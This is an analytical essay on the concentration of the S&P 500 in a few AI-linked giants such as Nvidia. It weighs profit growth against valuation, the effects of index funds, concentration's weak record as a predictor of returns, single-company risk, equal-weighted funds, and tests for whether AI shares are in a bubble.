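Nvidia's value rose from $350 billion around the end of 2022 to $3.5 trillion two years later, according to Of Dollars and Data's *Is There a Problem with Passive Investing?* By July 2026 it was worth $5.07 trillion. Its number of shares has changed little, so the split can use total value and total profit instead of per-share figures.

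Nvidia's profit rose from about $4.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $120 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. It earned another $58 billion in the following quarter, which brought its profit for the twelve months to April 2026 to about $160 billion.

| Nvidia | End of 2022 | July 2026 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $350 billion | $5,070 billion | 14.5 |
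| Profit over twelve months | $4.4 billion | $160 billion | 36 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |

Profits therefore account for more than the whole rise, because investors paid less per dollar of profit in 2026 than in 2022. Using 2022 as the starting year exaggerates this result somewhat, since Nvidia's profits had slumped that year and its ratio was high partly because investors expected them to recover. But even with the previous year's profit of about $9.8 billion as the starting point, profits grew 16-fold and the ratio fell slightly, from 36 to 32.

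Some of the 2026 profit did not come from selling chips. In the quarter to April, Nvidia's net profit of $58.3 billion was larger than its operating income of $53.5 billion, so the company must have had other income, probably gains on its stakes in other companies. Using Nvidia's adjusted profit for that quarter, $45.5 billion, would raise the July ratio from 32 to about 35, which doesn't change the conclusion.

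Nvidia's profits kept growing after July, reaching about $226 billion for the twelve months to late October. At its July value, the company would have a price-to-earnings ratio of only 22.

Apple's gain came mostly from a higher price-earnings ratio. Its market value rose from about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2022 to $4.6 trillion in July 2026, but its yearly profit grew only from about $100 billion in fiscal 2022 to $112 billion in fiscal 2025. Even if profit had grown another 20% by July 2026, the ratio would have risen from about 21 to 34. That rise would have multiplied Apple's market value by 1.65, while profit growth would have multiplied it by only 1.35.

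### The largest companies' share of profits

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May, in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, that the ten largest companies in the index earned 34% of its profits and made up 41% of its market value. If investors had paid the same for every dollar of profit in the index, the ten would have made up 34% of its value, so higher valuations account for the other 7 percentage points.

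On these figures, investors paid about 35% more per dollar of profit at the ten largest companies than at the other 490 or so. The 41% weight is high compared with other publishers' figures for the summer. If the weight were 39%, the premium would be about 25%.

The ten largest companies' share of profits has doubled since 1996, from about 17%. Their weight in the index was 17.7% in June 1995, so in the mid-1990s investors valued them almost the same as the rest of the index, relative to profits. Their weight is now 2.3 times as large, with a factor of 2 coming from their larger share of profits and about 1.16 from higher relative valuations. The top ten has changed since 1996, so these figures describe the largest companies at each date rather than a fixed group.

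One reason for the growing share of profits is that new technology tends to favour large companies, according to Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs. They have the money and staff to adopt it first, and they can spread the cost over more sales. Lichtenberg reports Mei's estimate that the top 1% of US companies made about 60% of all sales in the 1960s and 1970s and make about 80% now. Mei attributes roughly a third of the rise in US profit margins since 2000 to this growing concentration.

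The comparison with 2000 usually uses the forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the price by the profit analysts expect over the next twelve months. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial, a US brokerage, put technology shares at about 25 times expected profits in May 2026, compared with 58 times at the peak in 2000.

A forward ratio depends on analysts' profit forecasts, so it looks low when they expect too much. It does show that today's prices depend less on very high valuations than prices in 2000 did, and more on profits that the companies already earn or expect to earn soon. It doesn't show whether those profits will last, which matters more for whether AI shares are in a bubble.

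### Do index funds lift the largest companies?

Inigo Fraser Jenkins, a strategist at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, argues in Fortune (2025) that money going into index funds has amplified the dominance of the large technology companies. In his view, these funds make the biggest companies even bigger because they buy shares in proportion to each company's size.

Simple arithmetic suggests that money flowing into index funds doesn't by itself increase the largest companies' share of the index. If company A is worth $900 billion and company B $100 billion, an index fund that receives $10 billion buys $9 billion of A and $1 billion of B, which is 1% of each company. If buying 1% of a company moves every share price by the same percentage, the weights stay the same. Lamont makes this point about Nvidia and McDonald's in *Don't Blame Indexing for Your Problems*. He concludes that other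 investors, trading with one another, must have set the two companies' relative prices.

Prices may not move at all if investors move money into index funds from actively managed funds, whose managers choose which shares to hold. In the simplest model, active funds together hold the same mix of shares as the market, so they sell exactly what the index funds buy.

If the money is new to the stock market, the standard theory predicts that small companies gain most. New money makes investors willing to accept a lower reward for risk, which raises the prices of shares that move most strongly with the market, usually those of smaller companies.

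In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2025) built a model in which the largest companies gain instead. One version includes noise traders, investors who buy for reasons unrelated to a company's value. If they like one very large company so much that active funds consider it overpriced, those funds sell it short, meaning they sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. When an investor then moves her savings from an active fund to an index fund, demand for the shares rises, because the index fund buys them and the active fund had been betting against them.

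Other active funds can meet that demand by selling more shares short, but this exposes them to more risk. A fund that is short a million shares at $100 loses $5 million if the price rises by 5%. At $120, the same 5% rise costs it $6 million. As the price rises, betting against the company becomes riskier, fewer funds are willing to do it, and the price rises further. This matters little for a small company, because its price swings barely affect a fund's overall returns, but a company that makes up 8% of the market is large enough to affect them substantially.

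Even without noise traders, a switch to index funds can lift the largest companies if the index leaves out small ones, as the S&P 500 does. Jiang and colleagues calculated what would happen in a market of about 1,700 companies if index investors went from 10% to 60% of the total, with all of them coming from active funds:

| Setting in the model | Six largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
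| Index covers every company | 0% | 0% |
| Index covers only the 186 largest | +5% to +6% | About –0.5% |
| Same index, with noise traders buying half of the companies | About +10% if they buy it, +2% if not | About –0.5% |

These effects are modest for such a large shift. They also depend on the assumption that a company's dividends fluctuate more in dollars per share as they grow. Jiang and colleagues write that the main results would disappear without this assumption, though they find support for it in company data.

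Their evidence from actual markets suggests a larger effect. They compared share prices with flows into funds that track the S&P 500 over 99 quarters from 1996 to 2020. When flows were one standard deviation higher, the ten largest companies beat the index by an extra 0.69 percentage points that quarter, the 50 largest by 0.53 and the 200 largest by 0.15. Based on average flows, they estimated that index investing made a company that was always among the 50 largest rise 29% more than the index over the whole period.

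They also looked at the S&P 600, an index of small companies, and found no such effect among its largest members. This counts against the popular version of the argument, in which index funds push up the price of whichever stocks have the highest weight in an index. In their model, the effect occurs only when a company is large compared with the whole market.

Lorenzo Pandolfi, an economist who discussed an early draft at a conference, questioned the direction of the effect. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, Pandolfi (2022) pointed out that when large companies do well, so do index funds, which may attract investors. Jiang and colleagues later added a test based on paydays. Many Americans put part of each month's pay into index funds through their retirement plans, so more money arrives at the start of the month regardless of how share prices have moved. The largest companies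 did beat the index at those times, which makes reverse causation a less likely explanation for the whole result.

More seriously, the 29% may include price rises that did not last. The model gives a gap of at most about 4% between the largest companies and the index. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the market has fewer truly active investors than they assumed, or that prices partly fall back later. Tables from the 2022 draft, reproduced in Pandolfi's slides, show some evidence that prices fell back. Small companies in the index lagged behind large ones when money came in, then later recovered between a fifth and nine-tenths of the difference, depending on how the draft measured flows and returns.

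The valuation figures above are another reason to doubt a lasting effect of 29%. Index funds can raise a company's share price without raising its profit, so their effect should appear as a higher price-earnings ratio. But the ten largest companies' valuation relative to the index has risen by only about 16% since the mid-1990s. If the effect were a lasting 29%, something else must have lowered large companies' relative valuation over the same period, which is possible but needs an explanation.

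Lamont calls the model "arguably far-fetched". He works for Acadian Asset Management, which sells active management, so defending index funds doesn't obviously serve his employer. But he accepts that the same purchase could move Nvidia's price more than McDonald's. Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche have found that it probably would, because investors' demand for the largest shares responds less to price. Klement's explanation is that even active managers fear falling behind the index, so they keep Nvidia and Apple when the shares look expensive.

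Of Dollars and Data makes a different objection, that companies with more of their shares in index funds are not more expensive than others. This is weak evidence against Jiang and colleagues, because in their model the effect also depends on a company's size. The blog's example of Nvidia is more convincing. Active investors bid up the shares as the company repeatedly earned more than analysts had forecast. Its price-earnings ratio has fallen since 2022, so index funds can't account for most of the rise in its share price.

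The study also stops in 2020, as Powell notes in *How much passive investing is too much?*, and much of the rise in concentration came later. The five companies' weight has grown from about 20% in July 2020 to 30%. If index funds had raised the five companies' share prices by 29% relative to the index, their weight without that effect would be about 23%. With the model's figure of 4%, it would be about 29%. Index funds may therefore explain between 1 and 7 of the 30 percentage points, and the lower part of that range seems more likely.

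Chief Investment Officer's *Despite High Market Concentration, Investors Are Holding On* quotes fund managers who point to taxes and options, which could have similar effects. Many investors keep shares that have risen a lot because they would owe tax on the gain if they sold. When investors buy call options, which pay off if a share rises, the dealers who sell them often buy the share to protect themselves against that rise. Both can support the price of a share that is already popular, but the fund managers don't estimate by how much.

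### How AI links the five companies

The S&P 500 classifies Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft as information technology, Alphabet as communication services, and Amazon as consumer discretionary. These separate sectors make the five companies look more independent than they are, because a large part of Nvidia's revenue comes from capital spending by hyperscalers, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

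Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That is just over half of Nvidia's total revenue, though it includes spending by companies other than Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, such as Meta. Some of the remaining data-centre revenue also depends on hyperscalers, because smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave buy Nvidia's chips and rent computing power to Microsoft.

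If the hyperscalers bought 20% less, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion of revenue a quarter, or 10%. Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so its profit before tax would fall by about $9 billion. Its commitments to buy from suppliers have also risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it might have to keep paying for parts after its customers had cut their orders.

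The links also affect how profitable the group looks. Suppose Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips from Nvidia and spreads the cost over five years. Nvidia's profit before tax rises by about $7.5 billion immediately, while Microsoft records a cost of $2 billion in the first year. Together they report $5.5 billion more profit, although no customer outside the two companies has paid anything yet. Over the five years Microsoft records the whole $10 billion, so the pair ends up $2.5 billion worse off unless Microsoft's customers pay for the computing power. Part of the largest companies' 34% share of profits comes from this difference in timing, and that part will shrink when spending stops growing.

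The companies don't always gain or lose together. Alphabet designs its own AI chips, so it could gain while Nvidia loses if it used them in place of Nvidia's in its data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also compete for the same cloud customers. But all four need other businesses and consumers to keep paying more for AI.

Apple is an exception to these links because it has spent comparatively little on AI data centres. In July 2025 it was also behind Microsoft and Meta in developing AI products, according to *The S&P 500 is ‘extremely concentrated,’ Apollo economist says* (Rogelberg, 2025). Its shares had fallen about 12% since the start of that year, while Nvidia became the first listed company worth more than $4 trillion that month. A cut in AI spending would do little direct harm to Apple's sales, but its shares could still fall along with the others, especially because so much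 of their rise since 2022 came from a higher valuation.

### Technology's part in the index's gains

In May 2026 Goldman Sachs described the S&P 500 as "one big trade". Lichtenberg reports that the index had returned 10% since the start of the year and that technology shares had supplied 85% of that return, including 20% from Nvidia alone.

Goldman put Nvidia's weight at 9% in May, which implies a weight of about 8% at the start of the year and a return of about 25% since then. If technology made up 37% of the index, as it did at the end of July, technology shares as a whole had returned about 26% and the rest of the index only about 2%. Nvidia's return was about average for technology, so its contribution was large because of its size.

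Rogelberg cites a similar figure from Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that the ten largest companies had accounted for 54% of the market's return since January 2021. If he chose the ten by their size in 2025, the figure is high partly because of how he chose them. Companies usually become the largest because their shares rise more than others, so a list of the largest will nearly always include companies that contributed a great deal to past gains.

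Higher expected profits explain most of the index's gain in early 2026. Analysts had raised their profit forecasts for the index by 8% for both 2026 and 2027 since the start of the year, so the index's price relative to either year's expected profits had risen by only about 2%. But the higher forecasts came from the same part of the market as the gains. Goldman found that profit forecasts for 2027 had barely changed outside energy companies and companies that build or supply AI infrastructure.

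## Does a concentrated index lead to lower returns or larger losses?

High concentration has been a poor predictor of later average returns. But it makes an index's returns more variable, because trouble at one very large company moves the whole index. For the S&P 500, this effect is modest unless the largest companies fall together.

An investment's average return doesn't determine how much its returns vary. Suppose one fund earns 7% every year, while another has an equal chance each year of gaining 27% or losing 13%. Both earn 7% on average, but only the second can lose money.

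### Returns while concentration rises and falls

Mauboussin and Callahan divided the years from 1950 to 2023 into periods when the ten largest companies' share of the US market rose and periods when it fell. They calculated the yearly return, including dividends, of the S&P 500 or its predecessor in each.

| Period | Concentration | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1963 | Rising | 16.4% |
| 1964–1993 | Falling | 10.5% |
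| 1994–1999 | Rising | 23.5% |
| 2000–2013 | Falling | 3.6% |
| 2014–2023 | Rising | 12.0% |

Shares returned about 16% a year while concentration rose and 8% while it fell, taking the length of each period into account. The average for all years was 11.4%.

These results can't be used to forecast returns, because the same price changes move both concentration and the index. Suppose five companies make up 30% of an index and all the other shares gain 5% in a year. If the five gain 25%, the index gains 11% and their weight rises to about 34%. If they lose 15%, the index loses 1% and their weight falls to about 26%. An investor who knew that concentration would rise could expect a good year, but would first have to know how the largest companies' shares would perform.

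The dates of the peaks also become clear only afterwards. In July 2018, when Carlson first wrote about investors' worries over concentration, the S&P 500 stood at about 2,800. Concentration kept rising, and the index was at about 7,300 in early December 2026.

Mauboussin and Callahan also tested how the largest company at the end of each year, which investors could have identified at the time, performed over the following year. From 1950 to 2023, its shares trailed the S&P 500 by an average of 1.9 percentage points. In the last ten of those years they beat the index by an average of 15.9 points, so before 2014 they must have lagged by an average of nearly 5 points a year. The second- and third-largest companies beat the index over the whole period. The record before 2014 is a reason for caution about Nvidia, but it doesn't show how the index itself will do, because it only compares one company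 with the index.

### Goldman Sachs's 3% forecast

The best-known forecast of low returns from a concentrated index came from Goldman Sachs on 18 October 2024. Its analysts expected the S&P 500 to return 3% a year before inflation over the next ten years, with –1% at the low end of their range, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *The S&P 500's decade of eye-popping returns is over*. A 3% return would be lower than about 93% of ten-year returns since 1930, according to Wealth Professional's *Goldman predicts 3% return for S&P 500 over the next decade*.

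The model had five inputs: share valuations, concentration, how often the economy would shrink, companies' profitability and interest rates. The analysts measured valuation by dividing share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. The result was 38, higher than it had been 97% of the time. They also expected the economy to shrink in four quarters of the coming decade, compared with two in the previous decade, according to Business Insider.

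Concentration made the largest difference to the forecast. Without it, the model would have forecast returns of about 7% a year, and the estimated chance that shares would do worse than ten-year US government bonds would have been 7% instead of 72%.

Goldman argued that very large companies can't keep growing quickly. The bank found that companies whose sales had grown by more than 20% a year for a decade usually slowed sharply afterwards. When such companies make up much of an index, their slowdown reduces the index's profit growth.

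However, slower growth reduces returns only if share prices don't already allow for it. If investors have overestimated the largest companies' growth, those companies' shares will look expensive. The model already included valuation, so adding concentration may have counted part of the same problem twice. The history is also short for a model with five inputs, since 1930 to 2024 contains only nine complete, non-overlapping decades.

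In November 2025 Goldman forecast returns of 6.5% a year, even though the index had become more concentrated. Baystreet's *Goldman Sachs Sees US Stock Market Rising 11 In 2026* breaks this down into 6% growth in profit per share, a 1% yearly decline in valuations and a 1.4% dividend yield. None of the three is a deduction for concentration, although the bank still listed it as a risk. Peter Oppenheimer's team made the newer forecast, whereas David Kostin had led the earlier one, so the difference may reflect a new method more than a change of mind. Ro (2025) points out in *Goldman Sachs reminds us that the next decade of stock market returns* that the bank had also made ten-year forecasts in 2012 and 2020, and that such returns are hard to predict.

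Returns have so far been well above 3%. The S&P 500 closed at about 5,865 on the day of the forecast, up from about 5,719 on 23 September 2024 (Semenova, 2024). By 4 December 2026 it had gained a further 24% or so, a return of roughly 12% a year including dividends.

Two years of good returns don't refute a ten-year forecast. For returns to average the forecast 3% a year, shares would have to return only about 0.6% a year until October 2034. That would be very poor, but the S&P 500 did worse in the 2000s, when it lost 0.9% a year including dividends.

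### What followed earlier peaks?

The poor returns after 2000 are the strongest reason to expect low returns from a concentrated index. The three largest US companies at the end of 1999 were Microsoft, General Electric and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Over the next fourteen years, Microsoft's shareholders lost 1.0% a year, General Electric's 1.4% and Cisco's 5.6%. But these companies were much more expensive relative to their profits than the largest companies are now, so high valuations, rather than concentration, could explain the losses.

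What followed the 1960s peak was less clear. Over the thirty years after 1963, shares returned 10.5% a year, less than one percentage point below the average for 1950 to 2023. But between June 1965 and June 1975, the S&P 500 rose only about 13% while consumer prices rose about 70%, so even with dividends, investors at best roughly broke even after inflation.

Those ten years include the fall of the Nifty Fifty, the popular growth companies of the early 1970s. Russell Investments' *Market concentration and the Magnificent Seven* describes a JPMorgan chart showing that the S&P 500's HHI was high at that time. From January 1973 to October 1974, the index lost 48%. Over the same period, oil prices roughly quadrupled and US inflation passed 10%, so it's hard to say how much of the loss came from overpriced growth companies.

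The US stock market was highly concentrated in June 1932, and investors who bought then, after share prices had collapsed, earned excellent returns. *Concentrating on Concentration* (Haghani and White, 2026) cites the journalist Jason Zweig's finding that AT&T alone made up 12.7% of the market that month.

There are only three or four cases, depending on whether the mid-1960s and the Nifty Fifty count separately. They probably count as one, because Mauboussin and Callahan treat 1963 to 1993 as one long decline in concentration, which includes the crash of 1973–74. Three cases with such different results can't establish a general rule.

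Concentration can also fall without a crash. Suppose five companies' combined weight in the index drops from 30% to 20%. If the other shares stay flat, the five must lose about 42%, and the index falls 12.5%. If the five stay flat, the others must gain about 71%, and the index rises 50%.

24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026) reproduces figures from the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, showing that AI shares lost more than 13% in October 2026 while the rest of the S&P 500 gained 8%. The index lost only about 1%. Carlson's *A Strange Year in the Stock Market* (2026) found in mid-November that the other 493 companies were ahead of the "Magnificent Seven" for the year.

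### Would selling in concentrated markets have helped?

A better test of concentration as a forecast is a trading rule that uses only information investors had at the time. Kritzman and Turkington (2025) tested one in *The Fallacy of Concentration*, using US data going back to 1926. Each month, a hypothetical investor compared the market's concentration with its past levels. The higher it was by that standard, the more she moved from shares into cash.

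The investor who followed the rule held an average of 67.8% in shares and earned 4.7% a year more than cash. An investor who always kept 67.8% in shares earned 5.6% a year more than cash, with less volatility. The standard deviation of yearly returns was 10.7%, compared with 12.1% for the investor who followed the rule.

Much of the higher volatility in the test could come from changing the amount held in shares, whatever signal the investor followed. An investor who switches at random between 40% and 95% in shares has about 8% more volatility than one who always holds 67.5%, because the periods at 95% add more risk than the periods at 40% remove. The difference in the test was 13%.

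Haghani and White ran a similar test for 1925 to 2025 with three other measures of concentration. Reward for risk, measured as the return above cash divided by volatility, averaged 0.416 for the three rules based on these measures and 0.430 for a constant 60% in shares, a negligible difference. Selling because the market was concentrated did not help in either test, and the evidence that it did harm comes mostly from the first.

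Kritzman and Turkington also tested whether more concentrated sectors did worse in the following year. Across ten S&P 500 sectors over 26 years, they found no statistically significant link between concentration and returns, volatility or the largest fall during the year. But their method compares sectors within the same year, so it can't detect a risk that affects all sectors when the market as a whole becomes concentrated.

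### How much risk comes from single companies?

A share's price moves partly with the whole market and partly because of news about the company itself, such as a failed product. In an index of many companies, good news at some tends to offset bad news at others, but it does so less completely when a few companies make up much of the index.

If the companies' own shocks are independent of one another, the variance they add to the index is

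company-specific variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

where w is a company's weight and σ is the volatility that comes from its own news. If σ is the same for every company, this equals σ² times the HHI, the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose σ is 30% a year for each company. With an HHI of 0.019, the variance is 0.3² × 0.019 = 0.00171, and its square root, the volatility, is about 4.1%. For 500 equal holdings, the HHI is 0.002 and the volatility is about 1.3%. The S&P 500's HHI of at least 0.0217 at the end of August 2026 gives a volatility of about 4.4%. Nvidia's 8% weight accounts for about 30% of the index's variance in this calculation.

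Economists use the same sum to study how much large companies affect a whole economy. *Economic Networks* (2022) describes Xavier Gabaix's argument that shocks to individual companies matter more for national output when a few companies are very large. According to *A two-Factor Asset Pricing Model and the Fat Tail Distribution*, if company sizes are unequal enough, the market remains imperfectly diversified however many companies it contains.

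Concentration raises the index's total volatility by much less than the increase from 1.3% to 4.4%, because total volatility is the square root of the summed variances. If movements of the whole market contribute 14%, total volatility is √(14² + 1.3²), or about 14.1%, with equal holdings and √(14² + 4.4²), or about 14.7%, with the August weights.

### Shared exposure to AI spending

The calculation assumes that bad news for Nvidia does not make bad news for Microsoft or Amazon more likely. This is unrealistic because all three depend on demand for AI. If that demand disappointed investors, shares in several of the five companies would probably fall at once.

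The formula then has an extra term for every pair of companies, 2 × wᵢ × wⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their shocks. A correlation of 0 means the shocks are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. The table keeps σ at 30% and the market's own contribution at 14%, and applies the correlation only to the five companies.

| Index | Volatility from company and AI news | Total volatility |
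|---|---|---|
| 500 equal holdings | 1.3% | 14.1% |
| August 2026 weights, correlation 0 | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| August 2026 weights, correlation 0.3 | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| August 2026 weights, correlation 0.6 | 7.6% | 15.9% |

A correlation of 0.3 doubles the variance from this source. Apple's weaker link to AI spending lowers the true figure, but many companies outside the five raise it, including Broadcom, Micron and AMD.

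Volatility describes ordinary years better than crashes. If all five companies lost half their value and no other share moved, the S&P 500 would lose 15%, while an index with 500 equal holdings would lose 0.5%.

Lamont argues in *Higher Stock Market Concentration Does Not Mean Higher Risk* that weights alone are a poor measure of risk. When the US government split AT&T into seven regional companies in 1984, measured concentration fell, but he doubts that shareholders who owned all the pieces became any safer. This is a good objection to using the HHI by itself, but it also implies that the HHI understates risk when several of the largest companies depend on AI spending.

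Kritzman and Turkington also argue that investors needn't worry about concentration because large companies sell many products to many customers, which makes them safer. That is true of Amazon, but Nvidia gets more than half of its revenue from hyperscalers.

Their evidence on large companies is also mixed. They divided the S&P 500 since 1998 into five groups of equal total value. The group of the largest companies contained eight on average and the group of the smallest 328, yet their volatilities were similar, at 18.5% and 19.1% based on monthly returns. But the three middle groups had volatilities of only about 16%, so an index that shifts weight from medium-sized companies to the very largest may well become riskier. Turkington's employer, State Street, runs the SPY index fund and therefore benefits when investors keep such funds.

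Goldman Sachs took the opposite view in its 2026 outlook. Its strategist Ben Snider wrote that company-specific risk in the S&P 500 had risen with concentration, although he also called concentration "a clear positive" for the market in recent years.

### Equal-weighted funds

The remedy that advisers discuss most is a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts. The largest is Invesco's equal-weighted S&P 500 fund (ticker RSP). Every three months it resets each company to about 0.2% of the fund, selling some of the shares that have risen most and buying those that have lagged. The fund launched in 2003, and its assets first passed $100 billion in August 2026, as Greenberg (2026) reported in *Equal-weight S&P 500 fund breaks $100 billion mark as advisors diversify*.

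Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, use a formula that explains when such a fund does better than the ordinary index. Leaving out costs, dividends and changes in the list of companies,

log of (equal-weighted value ÷ index value) = change in diversity + ½ × accumulated dispersion

Diversity is the average logarithm of the companies' index weights, and it falls as the index becomes more concentrated. Dispersion measures how much shares move relative to one another. It can't be negative, so it always helps the equal-weighted fund.

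For example, suppose companies A and B start with equal market values, and an index fund and an equal-weighted fund each put $50 into both. In the first year A doubles and B halves, so both funds have $125. The equal-weighted fund then sells some of A and buys B until it holds $62.50 of each. If A halves and B doubles in the second year, the index fund has $100, while the equal-weighted fund has about $156 because it moved money from A to B. But if A doubles and B halves again, the equal-weighted fund still has about $156, while the index fund has $212.50 because it kept all its shares in A.

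Whether equal weighting beats the ordinary index depends heavily on the period. Ceco and colleagues write that equal weighting has done better in many markets and periods, but did badly during the dot-com bubble and the AI boom. In *There's a 750% Reason You Should Check Which S&P 500 ETF*, Burrows (2026) says the large weights of the biggest companies helped the ordinary index's returns over the past 20 years.

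From the start of 2026 to 26 August, the equal-weight fund RSP gained 15.95%, while an ordinary S&P 500 fund gained 12.37%, according to *Why 'equal weight' S&P 500 funds are having a moment* (Estrada, 2026). Morningstar's Brendan McCann told Estrada that Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple had lagged behind other technology companies and that several smaller companies had done exceptionally well. In October the equal-weighted index gained 4.8% and beat the S&P 500 by 5.7 percentage points, its largest monthly lead since April 2009, according to 24/7 Wall St.

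An equal-weighted fund also holds less technology, which made up 17% of the equal-weighted index in late August, compared with 38% of the ordinary one. It reduces the risk from a few giant companies but adds risk from smaller ones. In Kritzman and Turkington's data since 1998, the smallest 50 companies in the S&P 500 had a volatility of 27.9%, compared with 15.2% for the largest 50.

RSP charges 0.20% a year, or $20 on $10,000, while the cheapest ordinary S&P 500 funds charge about $3. Regular trading adds further costs. *RSP's Equal-Weight Trap* (Williams, 2026) claims in its headline that a $10,000 investment lost $27,800 to fees and rebalancing over ten years. Even if the investment had tripled, the fund's fees would have totaled less than $400, so nearly all of the $27,800 must come from something other than those fees. McCann thinks rebalancing might get harder if the fund's assets quadrupled.

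Ceco and colleagues propose switching gradually between the two kinds of fund, based on forecasts of diversity and dispersion. In a test on data from 1995 to 2024, the method earned more than either fund after trading costs of 0.15%. The extra return was not reliably significant once they allowed for other known influences on share prices, and nobody has shown that the method works with real money.

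### Other ways to reduce the risk

Economists disagree about whether investors should respond to a concentrated index. In a University of Chicago survey in early 2024, 30% of leading financial economists agreed that people who want a well-diversified share fund should consider alternatives to weighting by market value, while 45% disagreed and 25% were uncertain.

PWL Capital (2026) thinks investors shouldn't worry much about concentration, but suggests a significant holding of foreign shares for those who do. In November 2025, Goldman forecast that shares in most other regions would do better than those in the United States over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2025). Foreign shares help only if the fund holds less of the American giants, and foreign chip makers, such as those in South Korea and Taiwan, also depend on AI spending.

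Actively managed funds tend to do better against the index when concentration falls, because on average they own smaller companies than the index does. Mauboussin and Callahan found that 47% of these funds in the US beat their benchmarks in an average year of falling concentration, still less than half, compared with 30% when it was rising.

Many savers have some protection because they own more than an S&P 500 fund. According to Morningstar's *Is The U.S. Stock Market Too Concentrated?*, only 1.3% of participants in Vanguard-run retirement plans had all their money in a single share fund. Bonds and cash reduce losses whether only the largest companies fall or the whole market does, but they usually earn less than shares over long periods.

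Haghani and White would base that choice on expected returns and risk instead of concentration. In February 2026 they expected US shares to earn only about 1 percentage point a year more than inflation-protected government bonds over the long term, because share prices were so high. Their firm, Elm Wealth, manages money this way, so they have an interest in recommending it.

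## Are the shares of AI companies in a bubble?

Nobody can yet prove that AI shares are in a bubble, because the answer depends on future profits. The five companies' share prices have not risen fast enough to fit the pattern that often came before past crashes, though chip makers' prices may have. The spending on data centres is harder to defend, because it will pay off only if customers soon spend far more on AI than they do now. Their spending has been growing fast enough to make that possible, but the growth has recently slowed.

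### What would count as evidence?

A share price is too high only relative to a forecast of profits. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and pays all of it to shareholders, and its investors require an 8% return. If they expect profits to grow by 3% a year forever, the company is worth 100 ÷ (0.08 – 0.03), or $2,000 billion. If they expect 5% growth, it is worth 100 ÷ (0.08 – 0.05), or about $3,300 billion. A market value of $2,700 billion would therefore be much too high if the forecast is 3% growth, but a bargain if it is 5%.

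The economist Eugene Fama doubts that share prices have bubbles. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as a steep, irrational rise in prices followed by a predictable steep fall. This definition lets researchers test for bubbles without forecasting profits, by checking whether large price rises often come before large falls.

### Crashes after large price rises

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You ran this test on US industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, which the study defines as a fall of 40% or more from any high point in the next two years. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of such a crash.

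The table shows how the results change with the size of the rise. A boom here means a further return of at least 40% above that of safe assets over the next two years.

| Rise in two years, also relative to the market | Cases | Crashed | Boomed | Average return relative to the market, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
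| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 10% | –14% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 13% | –10% |

Fama was right about average returns after a doubling, which were no worse than the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, but the other 19 gained 46%. Average returns were clearly poor only after even larger rises, and there were so few of those cases that the poor returns could be partly chance.

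Even an investor who correctly expected a crash would have had trouble profiting from it. In the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked about six months after the industry first met the test, at a level 30% higher than when it did. Computer hardware met the test in March 1999, gained another 113% over the following 17 months, and then fell 68% from its peak. Computer software had also met it in October 1992, but no crash followed.

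The sample is effectively smaller than 21 crashes suggests, because nine of them came from two market peaks, in 1929 and 2000. Greenwood and colleagues got similar results from 107 cases in other countries, of which 53 crashed, but many of those cases also came from shared booms. The 80% in the last row is 12 cases out of 15, so the true chance of a crash after such a rise could easily be 60% or 95%.

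### Do AI shares fit the pattern?

The five companies in the August warning have gained too little relative to the index to reach even the first row of the table, where crashes were only slightly more common than usual. Their combined weight in the S&P 500 rose from 28.8% at the end of 2024 to about 30% at the end of August 2026, so they beat the index by only about 5% in those twenty months, while the index itself gained roughly 30%. By this test, neither a record weight nor a 20% yearly gain in the index is a warning sign.

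The US chip industry as a whole, by contrast, almost certainly met the test at some point in the two years to the end of 2024, because Nvidia is so large and its value rose tenfold over that period. Anyone who sold Nvidia at the end of 2024 because of the test missed a further gain of about 45% by July 2026.

Some chip shares then rose steeply again. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) put the value of Micron, a memory chip maker, at about $450 billion in March 2026. By the end of August, Micron was one of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, which required a value of about $900 billion. If chip makers as a group had again doubled relative to the market, the historical chance of a crash would be about one in two. The 27% fall in chip shares between early October and mid-November was not yet a crash by the study's definition.

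Greenwood and colleagues also found that a rise was more likely to end in a crash when share prices had become more volatile, the rise had sped up, young companies had gained more than old ones, many companies had issued new shares, and the whole market was expensive relative to its profits.

Some of these features are present. US shares are expensive by historical standards, and Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026. But the study counts a company as an issuer only if its number of shares grows by at least 5% in a year, and Alphabet's sale was about 2% of the company's value.

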